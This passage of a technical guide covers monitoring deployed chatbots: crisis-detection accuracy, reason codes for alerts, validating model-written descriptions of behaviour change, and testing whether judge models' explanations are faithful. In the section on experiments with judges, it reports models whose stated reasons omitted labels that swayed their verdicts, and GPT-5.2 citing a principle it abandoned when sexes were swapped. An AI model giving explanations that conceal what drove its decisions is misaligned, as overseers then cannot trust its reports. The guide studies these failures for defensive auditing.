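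Ash's live classifier did worse than the judge. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicide or self-harm risk that it had missed. If 1% of all the conversations involved such risk, as in the random sample, there were about 200 cases and the classifier caught about 60% of them. This estimate is very rough because it depends on the same six cases. But the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, so the two safeguards together did much better than the classifier alone.

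Chatbots still commonly struggle with indirect signs of crisis. The company Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same weakness in all five models they tested on 2,046 messages.

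They also found that recognising a crisis and responding well to it are separate abilities. Of three models, GPT-4o mini agreed most closely with human experts on which kind of crisis a message showed, but when answering the messages as a chatbot, it gave markedly more harmful replies than the best models. An operator who tests only how well a model detects crises could therefore miss harmful replies.

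Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens in 2026. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the group's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis response. The earlier version of ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these and the teen version for 23%, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. A reply can be helpful without a hotline number, but the teen version also referred to a specific kind of professional less often, in 58% of cases, down from 68%.

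Common Sense Media also held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts. None of these conversations triggered an alert to the parent. Wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). OpenAI replied that alerts start only three hours after the accounts are linked. The group said this applied to some of its accounts but not all.

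The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) includes OpenAI's response, which calls the findings inaccurate because most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. That timing would explain the missing alerts better than it would explain the missing hotline numbers. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because, as Common Sense Media had already noted, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the system fails to send an alert.

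### Stated distress and the prediction of suicide

All these tests assess whether a text shows signs of a crisis. Two clinicians can check this by reading the same conversation and comparing their answers. The tests don't assess whether the person will later attempt suicide, which a chatbot's operator rarely finds out.

Clinical research gives little reason to expect accurate predictions of suicide or self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review that pools earlier studies, found that algorithms rated more than half of the people who later harmed themselves again or died by suicide as low risk. In the studies' samples, 6% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. In a population where suicide is rarer, the review estimates that as few as 0.1% of such flags would be correct.

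High overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect people at risk. In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, the model with the best combined score of the three tested classified about 96% of adolescents correctly. But it identified only 30% of those who had attempted suicide, and only 27% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 2.7% of the group had made an attempt, so a model that labelled every adolescent safe would have been right about 97% of the time.

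Chatbot conversations, which these algorithms did not use, might contain better evidence. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29, had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents, best friend and therapist. She had described it to ChatGPT for months. But many people may not tell a chatbot either. *Two-Stage Voting* cites a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

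An operator should word an alert as "the user stated a plan" rather than "the user will attempt suicide". The alert is correct if the user stated a plan, even if they never act on it. The absence of an alert is not evidence that a user is safe.

### Privacy, deterred disclosure and unequal errors

Rottenberg's case is a strong argument for detection, because the chatbot had evidence that nobody else had. A detector can also offer help within seconds at any hour. It is unknown whether an alert would have saved her.

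Crisis detection raises a privacy objection because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a detector has to scan everyone's messages to find the few people in crisis. With 99% specificity, it flags about seven people who are not in crisis for every one who is. If staff read all the flagged conversations, those seven lose their privacy for no benefit. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the private nature of these conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

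Defenders of detection can reply that software already processes every message to answer it, and that a banner like Anthropic's can appear without anyone reading the conversation. This is convincing for automatic help, but much less so once staff read the conversation or the operator contacts someone else. Limiting what others see reduces the intrusion. For example, parents who receive an alert from ChatGPT don't get full transcripts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Stored notes such as safety summaries also need a deletion date, because they record people's mental health.

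Detection may also stop people from speaking openly. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel they are a burden to others and the chatbot doesn't judge them. If they learn that mentioning suicide can lead to a call to their family, some may stop mentioning it or use coded language. The evidence for this is indirect, but the concern is serious because a detector depends on what people choose to write.

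Whether users are deterred from disclosing a crisis probably depends on how the chatbot responds. A helpline number probably deters few people, while an unexpected call to a relative could deter many. An operator can explain beforehand what the chatbot will do, and contact other people only when a user states an explicit plan or has agreed to the contact. If explicit statements become rarer after a policy change, the operator can't assume that fewer people are in danger. It helps to check whether indirect and coded statements have become more common at the same time.

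The detector may also make more errors for some groups than for others. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages, so their results don't show how well the classifier works in Polish. If 5% of the example chatbot's users write in Polish, and the detector's sensitivity is 60% for them and 90% for everyone else, it would miss 30 of the 75 Polish speakers in crisis each week, instead of seven or eight. Overall sensitivity would still be 88.5%, which would barely show the problem. Dialects and teenage slang could cause the same problem within English, and could also increase false alerts.

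Where the detector misses more cases in some language or age groups, the operator can measure errors separately for each group and lower the threshold for those groups. This is better than switching the detector off, which would treat the groups equally but help nobody. Lower thresholds produce more false alerts, so the operator needs reviewers who read the languages affected. Small groups also provide few real cases to learn from. With 75 Polish speakers in crisis a week, a random sample of 1,000 Polish-speaking users would include only one or two of them, so the operator also needs test messages from clinicians who work in Polish.

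## Writing a named reason for each alert

When a crisis alert reads "the user stated a plan", a reviewer can check that claim against the conversation. A drift alert that reads "drift 0.57" contains no such claim, and nobody can dispute the number without knowing what it measures and what value would be normal. Counting such alerts is also pointless, because one score of 0.57 may come from a new greeting and another from bad advice about medicines. An auditor can't repeat the calculation a year later unless someone recorded the baseline and the detector version.

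US lenders aren't allowed to give applicants a reason of this kind. A lender that turns someone down has to name the main reasons, and failing to reach a qualifying credit score doesn't count as one, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade body America's Credit Unions.

### Trigger, evidence and cause

The reason for an alert can be the rule that fired (the trigger), the data that made it fire (the evidence) or whatever produced those data (the cause). The pharmacy chatbot's refusal rate rose from 4% in June to 6% in August. Suppose its operator samples 20,000 requests a month and has a rule that fires when the monthly rate passes 5.5%. That rule is the trigger, and the 1,200 refusals in August's sample are the evidence. As for the cause, the operator knows that a larger share of medical requests accounts for 1.2 of the two percentage points, but doesn't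 yet know why the chatbot has also become stricter with those requests.

The operator can always state the trigger, because the software can log which rule fired. The evidence is usually available too, unless someone has deleted the conversations or the detector scores a whole history without identifying any message in it.

Finding the cause often takes days. Miao and colleagues note that an endpoint test can't identify it, and providers' notes may not help either, since *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes the performance changes from updates as poorly documented. An operator can make the search easier by logging each part of the system separately. If a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, a bad answer may come from the wrong document or from a misreading of the right one, and Naveed and colleagues point out that only separate checks can show which.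 They also found that software now does much of the detection, while investigation still depends heavily on people.

Engineers usually learn the cause after the alert is filed, so the reason code should name the trigger or a pattern in the evidence. If an engineer files the August alert under "provider's new filter" and the guess is wrong, every later count of filter problems will include that alert. It is safer to file it under "refusal rate above baseline" and record the cause in a separate field as unknown, suspected or confirmed. The engineer can then list the filter as a suspected cause and confirm it only after a test, and the reason code stays the same whatever the test shows.

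### The alert record

The table shows a complete record for the August alert and another for a crisis alert. The codes and figures are invented.

| Field | Refusal alert | Crisis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code and version | REF-02, list version 5: refusal rate above baseline | CRI-01, list version 5: user states a suicide plan |
| Plain sentence | "The chatbot refused 6% of sampled requests in August, up from 4% in June." | "The user stated a plan for suicide and a time." |
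| Measure and value | Share of requests refused: 6.0% | Classifier's score for a stated plan: 0.91 |
| Baseline | 4.0%, from 20,000 requests in June | None, because a crisis signal need not be unusual |
| Threshold | 5.5% in a month | 0.80 |
| Evidence links | The 1,200 refusals and the counts by topic | Messages 14 and 17, in a separate encrypted store |
| Detector version | Judge model 7, instructions 3 | Classifier 12 |
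| Confidence | 95% interval of 5.7% to 6.3%, from sampling alone | Reviewers confirmed 57% of past alerts with this code |
| Cause status | Partly confirmed: more medical requests. Unknown: stricter replies to them | Unknown. Check whether an earlier reply made things worse |
| Reviewer | Name and date | Staff number and time |

The confidence field should give an interval for an alert about a rate and, for an alert about a single conversation, the share of similar alerts that turned out to be correct. The classifier's score of 0.91 can't replace that share because it doesn't account for how rare real cases are.

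The crisis record leaves out the user's words, name and account. It has a case number, which a separate store links to the messages. The crisis reviewer on duty can open the messages, and the software logs each time anyone does. A manager counting the crisis alerts from August sees only codes, dates and languages.

The plain sentence should also leave out details that could identify the user. "The user plans to jump from the bridge beside her school" would identify her to anyone who knows the town. The reviewer can see how urgent the case is from "a plan for suicide and a time". Even the code alone is sensitive health information once someone can connect it to an account, so the link between the two needs a deletion date. After that date the operator can still count the alert, but nobody can check whether the reviewer was right. An audit of crisis alerts must therefore happen before the messages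 are deleted.

If a reviewer later decides that the code was wrong, the correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one. Overwriting the first code would hide the mistake, and the operator needs to know how often such mistakes happen.

### Rules, concept detectors and contributions

The simplest way to give each alert a reason is to name the rule that triggered it. Anyone with the counts can check a rule such as "monthly refusal rate above 5.5%". But a rule covers only what somebody anticipated, and one event can set off several rules. A grouped alert can list the names of all those rules, starting with the one whose measure passed its limit by the most standard errors.

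Simple counts can't show that a user has stated a plan or that a reply is flattering, so the operator can train a separate detector for each concept and build the alert from their results. A reviewer then sees "stated plan, said goodbye to friends" instead of "risk 0.91", and can tell which detector failed if the conversation contains no plan. The operator can also test each detector on its own labelled examples.

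Separate detectors make the reason for each alert clear, but their false alarms add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of users a week, together they wrongly flag about 1%. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, that increase would lower the share of crisis alerts that are correct from 57% to 12%. The operator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for each detector or by requiring two weaker signs to appear together.

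An existing score can sometimes be split into parts. Suppose a drift score of 0.57 is a weighted sum of changes in four measures, with refusals contributing 0.31, referrals to a pharmacist 0.14, reply length 0.08 and greetings 0.04. Refusals make up 54% of the total, so the alert gets the refusal code, with the other parts attached.

The split is less clear when the parts interact. A crisis classifier might score a message 0.1 if it contains neither a goodbye nor a date, 0.2 if it contains one, and 0.7 if it contains both. Adding the goodbye first credits it with 0.1 of the increase and the date with 0.5. Adding the date first reverses those amounts. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the credit over every order and gives each sign 0.3. Those figures add up to the full increase of 0.6, but they don't show that either sign alone adds only 0.1. A better reason for the alert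 would be "a goodbye together with a date".

A score can also be broken down only into the parts used to compute it. An embedding distance is computed from thousands of unnamed numbers, so telling a reviewer which number contributed most would not help them understand the alert.

### Descriptions written by a language model

When a score has no named parts, the operator can have a language model read texts from two periods and describe how they differ. The description may be wrong, so the operator has to test it on texts the model hasn't seen.

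Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, call this task D5. Their system gives a language model samples from two collections and a statement of what the user wants to learn. The model proposes descriptions, such as "mentions lack of legroom" for one of two sets of airline reviews. A second model then judges whether each description is true of each text. The validity of a description $h$ is the difference between the two shares:

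$$V(h) = \Pr_{A}[h \text{ is true}] - \Pr_{B}[h \text{ is true}]$$

For the pharmacy, a model given 20 pairs of replies from June and August might output the candidate reason "tells the user to ask a pharmacist instead of answering". Suppose this is true of 14% of 400 unseen August replies and 6% of 400 unseen June replies, which gives a validity of 0.08. If the months didn't differ, an increase this large would occur by chance about seven times in 100,000.

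To measure accuracy, Zhong and colleagues made 300 pairs of collections that differed in a known way and in a more obvious way that was irrelevant to the stated goal. For example, one collection might be all in English and mostly about sport, and the other all in French and mostly about art. GPT-4 named the right difference in 27% of cases when the system checked its proposals, and in 8% without checking. Accuracy with checking fell to 15% when GPT-4 wasn't told the goal. Current models would probably do much better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but the drop without a stated goal suggests that an operator should tell the model which measure raised the alert.

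There is less evidence from real collections. The system produced 3,296 descriptions, and the researchers paid people to check 21 of them, of which 13 passed. The unchecked descriptions are probably less reliable, because the researchers chose the 21 partly for seeming likely to pass.

Differences in the questions can distort this method's results, as they can distort a refusal rate. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, avoid the problem by sending both versions of a model the same prompts. Software groups the prompts by subject, and a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes one description of how the versions differ. Another model reads the description and a new answer, without being told which version wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits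 each version. The description passes if these scores separate the two versions better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

Their first experiment compared the same Gemini model with and without an instruction to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas with four runs each, and in every run at least one validated description identified the persona. This is encouraging for an operator who suspects that a system prompt has changed, although the researchers had chosen personas that show up clearly in text.

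They also tested models altered with other people's methods. After ten factual edits to a Llama model, one of them about the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR. A standard test that measured only whether the model would answer yes or no showed almost no change. For another Llama model, which had been trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. On prompts that asked the model to complete facts about people and things, about ten of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. Finding no difference on one kind of prompt therefore doesn't rule out differences on others.

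The pharmacy can get matched answers by replaying June's stored questions to the current chatbot. Pope and colleagues put the cost at about nine cents per description, so 50 would cost less than five dollars. They recommend the method for audits after the event rather than live monitoring. A rule or control chart can raise the alert, and the descriptions can follow an hour later.

A validated description is evidence about a model's behavior, but it may not identify the cause. "Mentions Albania more often" was true of the edited model, and the edits were the likely cause, but the researchers could connect the two only because they knew what had been edited. A description can also combine several claims, and passing the test doesn't show that each one is true. One description that passed said that a model reasons step by step, states its limits as an AI and is open about its reasoning. A reviewer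 who wants to use such a description as a reason should test each claim separately.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such descriptions are false when nobody tests them. They had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. One of the five methods was to ask the model about its own behaviour. The researchers then tried to reproduce each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. Depending on the method, between about 40% and 95% of the claims were false. An operator who pastes a model's untested explanation into an alert record should expect similar results.

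Adding a statistical test brought the share of false claims down to about 10%, the target, but it also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. The test uses e-values, the betting scores described earlier for drift alarms. With $K$ candidate descriptions and a target false discovery rate of $\alpha$, it keeps the $k$ candidates with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

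$$k \times E_{(k)} \geq \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

Here $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. With 20 candidates and a target of 10%, the right side is 200. Suppose the four largest e-values are 240, 130, 70 and 45, and the rest are small. The products $kE_{(k)}$ are then 240, 260, 210 and 180, so the three candidates with the largest e-values pass.

This standard is demanding. With one common conversion, $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$, the pharmacist description has an e-value of about 60 and would fail if none of the other 19 candidates did well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues use, would accept it easily, since its limit for the smallest p-value is 0.005. So would the stricter version for overlapping tests, which has a limit of about 0.0014. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is enough when the operator tests a fixed set of candidates once. E-values are worth using despite their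 strictness when a program keeps proposing descriptions and collecting data. Madras and colleagues also developed DISCO for that case, and it found more true patterns than comparable methods at the same target. DISCO assumes that the model stays the same throughout the test, which an operator investigating a suspected change can't assume.

### Reasons in credit and content moderation law

Two laws show what happens when organisations have to give large numbers of people a reason. Neither covers internal monitoring alerts, but both deal with problems that an operator will meet.

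The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they turn down an application, and Regulation B sets out how. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes an argument from the legislative history of the 1976 amendments that people gain more from learning of a specific problem, such as their short residence in the area, than from hearing that they missed the lender's standards. Citing "internal standards" is therefore not enough. The regulation includes a sample form with a checklist of reasons, such as too few credit references.

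With a checklist, it is easy to tick whichever box is closest. Under the regulation's appendix, a lender that does this fails to comply if the box isn't the factor it actually used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references". A lender that often relies on a reason missing from the form should add it. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US federal rules, still had these provisions in its copy of the regulation, which it last checked for updates on 24 August 2026.

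According to America's Credit Unions, the regulation does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may read "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A chatbot operator should require more detail in alerts, because "refusal rate" alone could mean a rise or a fall, and the two call for different responses.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all hosting services, including social networks, since February 2024. A service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends an account, must normally send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service that the post broke and why, whether software was involved, and how to appeal. The first three correspond closely to the evidence, reason code and detector fields of an alert record.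 The right of appeal is worth copying too, at least where an alert leads the operator to restrict someone's account.

Requiring specific reasons does not make them consistent. One moderator might file an insulting post under harassment and another under hate speech, each with a sensible explanation. The user would have something to contest, but the totals for the two categories would partly reflect who was on shift. The same thing can happen with alerts, so the operator should have two reviewers independently assign codes to the same 100 alerts. Cohen's kappa measures how much better they agree than chance would predict:

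$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If they agree on 82 alerts ($p_o$ = 0.82) and would have agreed on 40 by chance ($p_e$ = 0.40), kappa is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. The disagreements usually matter more than the kappa value because they show which definitions overlap.

### Closed lists and new reasons

With a closed list of reasons, the operator can compare this month's alerts with last month's but can't name a fault that nobody foresaw. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how much a fixed list misses. Its system had a language model propose traits that distinguish two models' answers, such as a formal or a friendly tone. Two judge models scored the answers on each trait, and the system dropped traits on which the judges barely agreed or the two compared models barely differed. It then used the answers that the remaining traits had failed to tell apart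 to propose more traits.

The researchers tried this on answers from Llama 3 and its rivals GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A fixed list of ten common traits identified which model had written an answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Traits from one round of discovery were right 69% of the time, and traits from three rounds were right 80% of the time. The judges agreed slightly more on the fixed traits, with an average kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.46 for the discovered ones. A second run may also produce different traits, so an operator who relied only on discovered traits couldn't tell whether a fault had become more common or had just been given a new name.

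Free-form descriptions can also miss serious faults. When Dunlap and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with people's, their system found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had noticed, but it did not find that ChatGPT may make up facts. The list should therefore include a code for invented facts even if no model proposes one.

The best arrangement is a closed list of reasons that includes a temporary code, "unclassified", for alerts that fit no other code. In May 2025, a reviewer at xAI could have filed Grok's remarks about South Africa under it, with a tested description such as "raises South African politics in reply to unrelated questions". Without that code, the reviewer would have had to choose something like "off-topic reply", which would have made the alert look routine.

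An unclassified alert needs a deadline for classification, or alerts will pile up under that code. One day is reasonable if someone could be in danger, and ten working days otherwise. Staff should respond to the user or the fault without waiting for a code. At the deadline, a named person has to assign an existing code, create a provisional one, or close the alert as unexplained and keep the evidence. The operator should also chart how often reviewers use "unclassified". If the count is normally ten alerts a month and suddenly rises to 30, either something new is happening or the list of codes is out of date.

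For minor faults, it makes sense to wait for several cases before adding a provisional code. A single case is enough for a serious fault, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm in a way that no existing code covers. A provisional code becomes permanent once a second reviewer, using only its written definition, picks out the same alerts as the first.

Reviewers should split a code when it covers cases that need different responses. "Refusal rate above baseline" might become "more refusals of the same requests" and "more requests on topics the chatbot often refuses", since only the first suggests that the chatbot has changed. If the old code had ten alerts a month and the new ones have six and four, a chart of the old code would show a drop to zero that looks like an improvement. Keeping the old code as a heading for both preserves the total. Reviewers can also recode a sample of past alerts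 to estimate how many would have fallen under each new code.

Merging two codes makes sense when reviewers can't tell them apart and would respond to both in the same way. Model-written reasons are especially likely to need merging. For example, when the D5 system of Zhong and colleagues compared airline reviews, it produced one description about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff. Rarity alone is not a good reason to merge, because a rare code may be the only record of a dangerous fault.

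The operator can retire a code after removing the feature or detector it refers to. The operator should never reuse the code's number, because a later reader would mistake old alerts for new ones. Old alerts keep the code and list version they were filed under, and every change to the list needs a date, an explanation and the approver's name. If the pharmacy withdraws REF-02 in version 6, an auditor who opens the August alert two years later should still be able to look up what REF-02 meant in version 5.

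## Checking that the stated reason is the true one

An auditor can look up what a reason code meant in a given version of the list, but the list doesn't show whether the code was right for a particular alert. An explanation is faithful only if it states what determined the output. Suppose a judge model files a conversation under "user states a suicide plan" and writes that the user named a day. The user did name a day, so the reason is plausible. But if the user's swearing actually triggered the alert, the judge would have raised it even if the user hadn't named a day, and it may miss a calmer user who does name one.

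### Experiments on judges' explanations

Early experiments tested models that answer questions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards certain answers and found that the models' step-by-step explanations justified those answers without revealing the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, which reasoning models often followed but rarely mentioned. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) summarises both studies and applies the same idea to models that act as judges.

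Researchers had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers to each of 100 factual questions and explain its choice. They labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. Swapping the dates therefore changed at least 30 of the 100 choices, but none of the explanations mentioned the dates.

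*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of invented label. Swapping the date labels on short stories shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but its explanations again did not mention the dates. An explanation may also include a label that made little difference. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only three percentage points. All six judges are older models, so labels may influence current models less.

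*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a remedy on five small open models acting as judges. The judges mostly compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as written by a language model and the other by an older program. After each verdict, the researchers revealed that the labels were the wrong way round. The judges then changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, although the texts had not changed. When they had to quote their evidence first and then score only from those quotes, they changed 5 to 22%. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped.

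An operator can copy the successful method by having the judge select messages in one step and assign a code based only on those messages in the next. The judge could still select the messages for a bad reason. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

Other evidence is more favourable to models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is the gain as a share of the possible gain:

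$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Explanations that raise the predicting models' accuracy from 70% to 79% score 30%, because they close 9 of the 30 percentage points between 70% and perfect accuracy. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But 5 to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

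These cases were short profiles with two possible answers, much simpler than a long conversation. An operator can use a judge's explanation as a suggestion about where to look, but still has to test it. Because models' output varies, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, so it makes sense to repeat each test several times.

### Testing an evidence claim

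The operator can rerun a detector on an edited conversation and see what changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, measures how far a model's confidence falls when the cited passage is missing, and how well the passage supports the prediction by itself. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, count changed verdicts instead, which suits alerts. For $N$ alerts, where $x_i$ is a conversation and $e_i$ the passage cited from it, the two measures are

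$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{no alert for } x_i \text{ without } e_i\}$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{alert for } e_i \text{ alone}\}$$

For example, the crisis alert in the earlier record cites messages 14 and 17 and has a threshold of 0.80. The reruns might give these scores.

| Version of the conversation | Score | Alert |
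|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.91 | Yes |
| Without messages 14 and 17 | 0.24 | No |
| Only messages 14 and 17 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Without two other messages | 0.90 | Yes |
| With a different home town | 0.91 | Yes |

The stated reason passes these tests. The alert depends on the two cited messages, and they are enough to cause it. Removing two other messages checks that the score doesn't fall whenever any message is removed. Changing the home town is the same kind of test as swapping the dates on GPT-4o's answers. If that change had dropped the score to 0.60, the detector would have been using a detail unrelated to a suicide plan.

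Edited conversations can be unlike the detector's usual input, and that alone may change its score. Retraining the detector on edited text reduces this problem, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the test then no longer applies to the deployed model. It is simpler to replace the cited messages with neutral ones of similar length.

Deletion can also make a true reason look false. Suppose another user writes "I've written the letters. It'll be Friday" in message 14 and "After Friday nobody will have to worry about me" in message 31, and the record cites only message 14. The full conversation scores 0.93. It still scores 0.89 without message 14 and 0.90 without message 31, so deleting either message alone makes it seem irrelevant. Without both, the conversation scores 0.21. Message 14 alone scores 0.87, so it was a sufficient reason. If an alert remains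 after the cited passage is deleted, the operator should test that passage alone, then keep deleting other passages until the alert disappears, and record every passage that was sufficient.

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, found the same problem in systems with exact rules. Under US public housing rules, a family is ineligible if it has too many assets or if it owns a suitable home. A language model correctly told a family to which both rules applied that its assets were too high, but the family would still be turned down if it fixed only that. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% cited nothing that the applicant could change to reverse the decision. An operator who restricts someone's account should therefore give every reason that was sufficient on its own.

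Sometimes two signs raise an alert only together, like the goodbye and the date in the earlier scoring example, so removing either one ends the alert. The stated reason is most doubtful when removing the cited passage doesn't end the alert and the passage alone doesn't trigger it.

Asking a language model whether a passage is sufficient is a poor substitute for these reruns. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) had four open models list their reasons for calling texts toxic, then asked the models whether each reason was enough. One toxic element is enough to make a text toxic, but the models often did not confirm that a reason they had given was enough.

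### Assigning codes blind

To check whether a conversation supports its code, reviewers can read the conversation without seeing the code or the plain sentence, and choose a code themselves. Suppose two reviewers do this for 100 alerts, and their kappa with each other is 0.70, but each reviewer's kappa with the software is 0.45. The definitions are then clear enough for people to use, and the software is applying them badly. If the reviewers reached only 0.45 with each other, the operator would need to fix the definitions first. With 100 alerts, a kappa of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.12 either way.

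Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand to check the software that scored them. The software's verdict differed from the hand label on nine, and in eight of these the software's verdict was more favourable.

Language models can't yet replace the reviewers. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages were sufficient to explain court outcomes, but their agreement with a legal expert was typically low, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4. The test used 30 documents, so those figures are uncertain.

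High agreement among reviewers shows that the conversation supports the code, but the detector may have based its alert on something else. Banerjee and colleagues found that when a model explains a non-English text in English, it can cite words that seem right to people but had less effect on its verdict. They asked two small models whether one sentence followed from another. When Qwen2.5-7B explained Hindi examples in Hindi, removing the cited words changed 72% of its verdicts, compared with 46% when it explained them in English. Across languages, the words cited in English explanations often matched people's choices better. An operator with English-speaking reviewers should therefore have the detector explain itself in the user's language and then translate the explanation.

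### Testing a causal claim

A detector can correctly detect a rise in refusals while the record gives the wrong cause. The quickest check is to compare the start of the rise with the change log. This rules out any change made after the rise began, but it can't prove that a change made just before was the cause, since a busy team may have made ten others in the same fortnight.

Replaying old inputs gives better evidence. In the pharmacy example, the chatbot refused 10% of medical questions in June and 12% in August. Suppose the log shows two changes in late July, a new line in the system prompt and a new document index. The operator replays June's 5,000 sampled medical questions on the old and new configurations and again gets refusal rates of 10% and 12%, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise.

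Next, the operator reverses one change at a time. If restoring either the old prompt or the old index returns the rate to 10%, the rise needs both changes, and an engineer who tested only one would wrongly blame that one alone. If instead each change alone is enough to raise the rate to 12%, reversing one at a time has no effect, and both look harmless. This is the same problem as with the two messages that each mentioned Friday.

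Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 configurations. The operator can instead remove the changes one at a time from the new configuration and add them one at a time to the old one, which takes 20 runs plus the two originals. This catches both patterns, though it can miss more complicated ones. If a provider no longer offers the old version, the operator can't reverse the provider's change, and the cause should usually stay "suspected".

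### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three separate causes. The dates and models come from Anthropic.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful and repetitive, with odd choices of tools |
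| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its staff's own use and its tests did not reproduce the problems.

For the first change, earlier tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, which Anthropic accepted in return for much shorter delays. The bug was harder to see because it appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, and because two unrelated experiments interfered. One, on message queues, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the software displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison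 had 11 of them open and estimated he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The length limits had passed earlier tests, but those tests were too narrow. If the 3% drop that Anthropic later found means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 tasks per version by the sample-size formula given earlier, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

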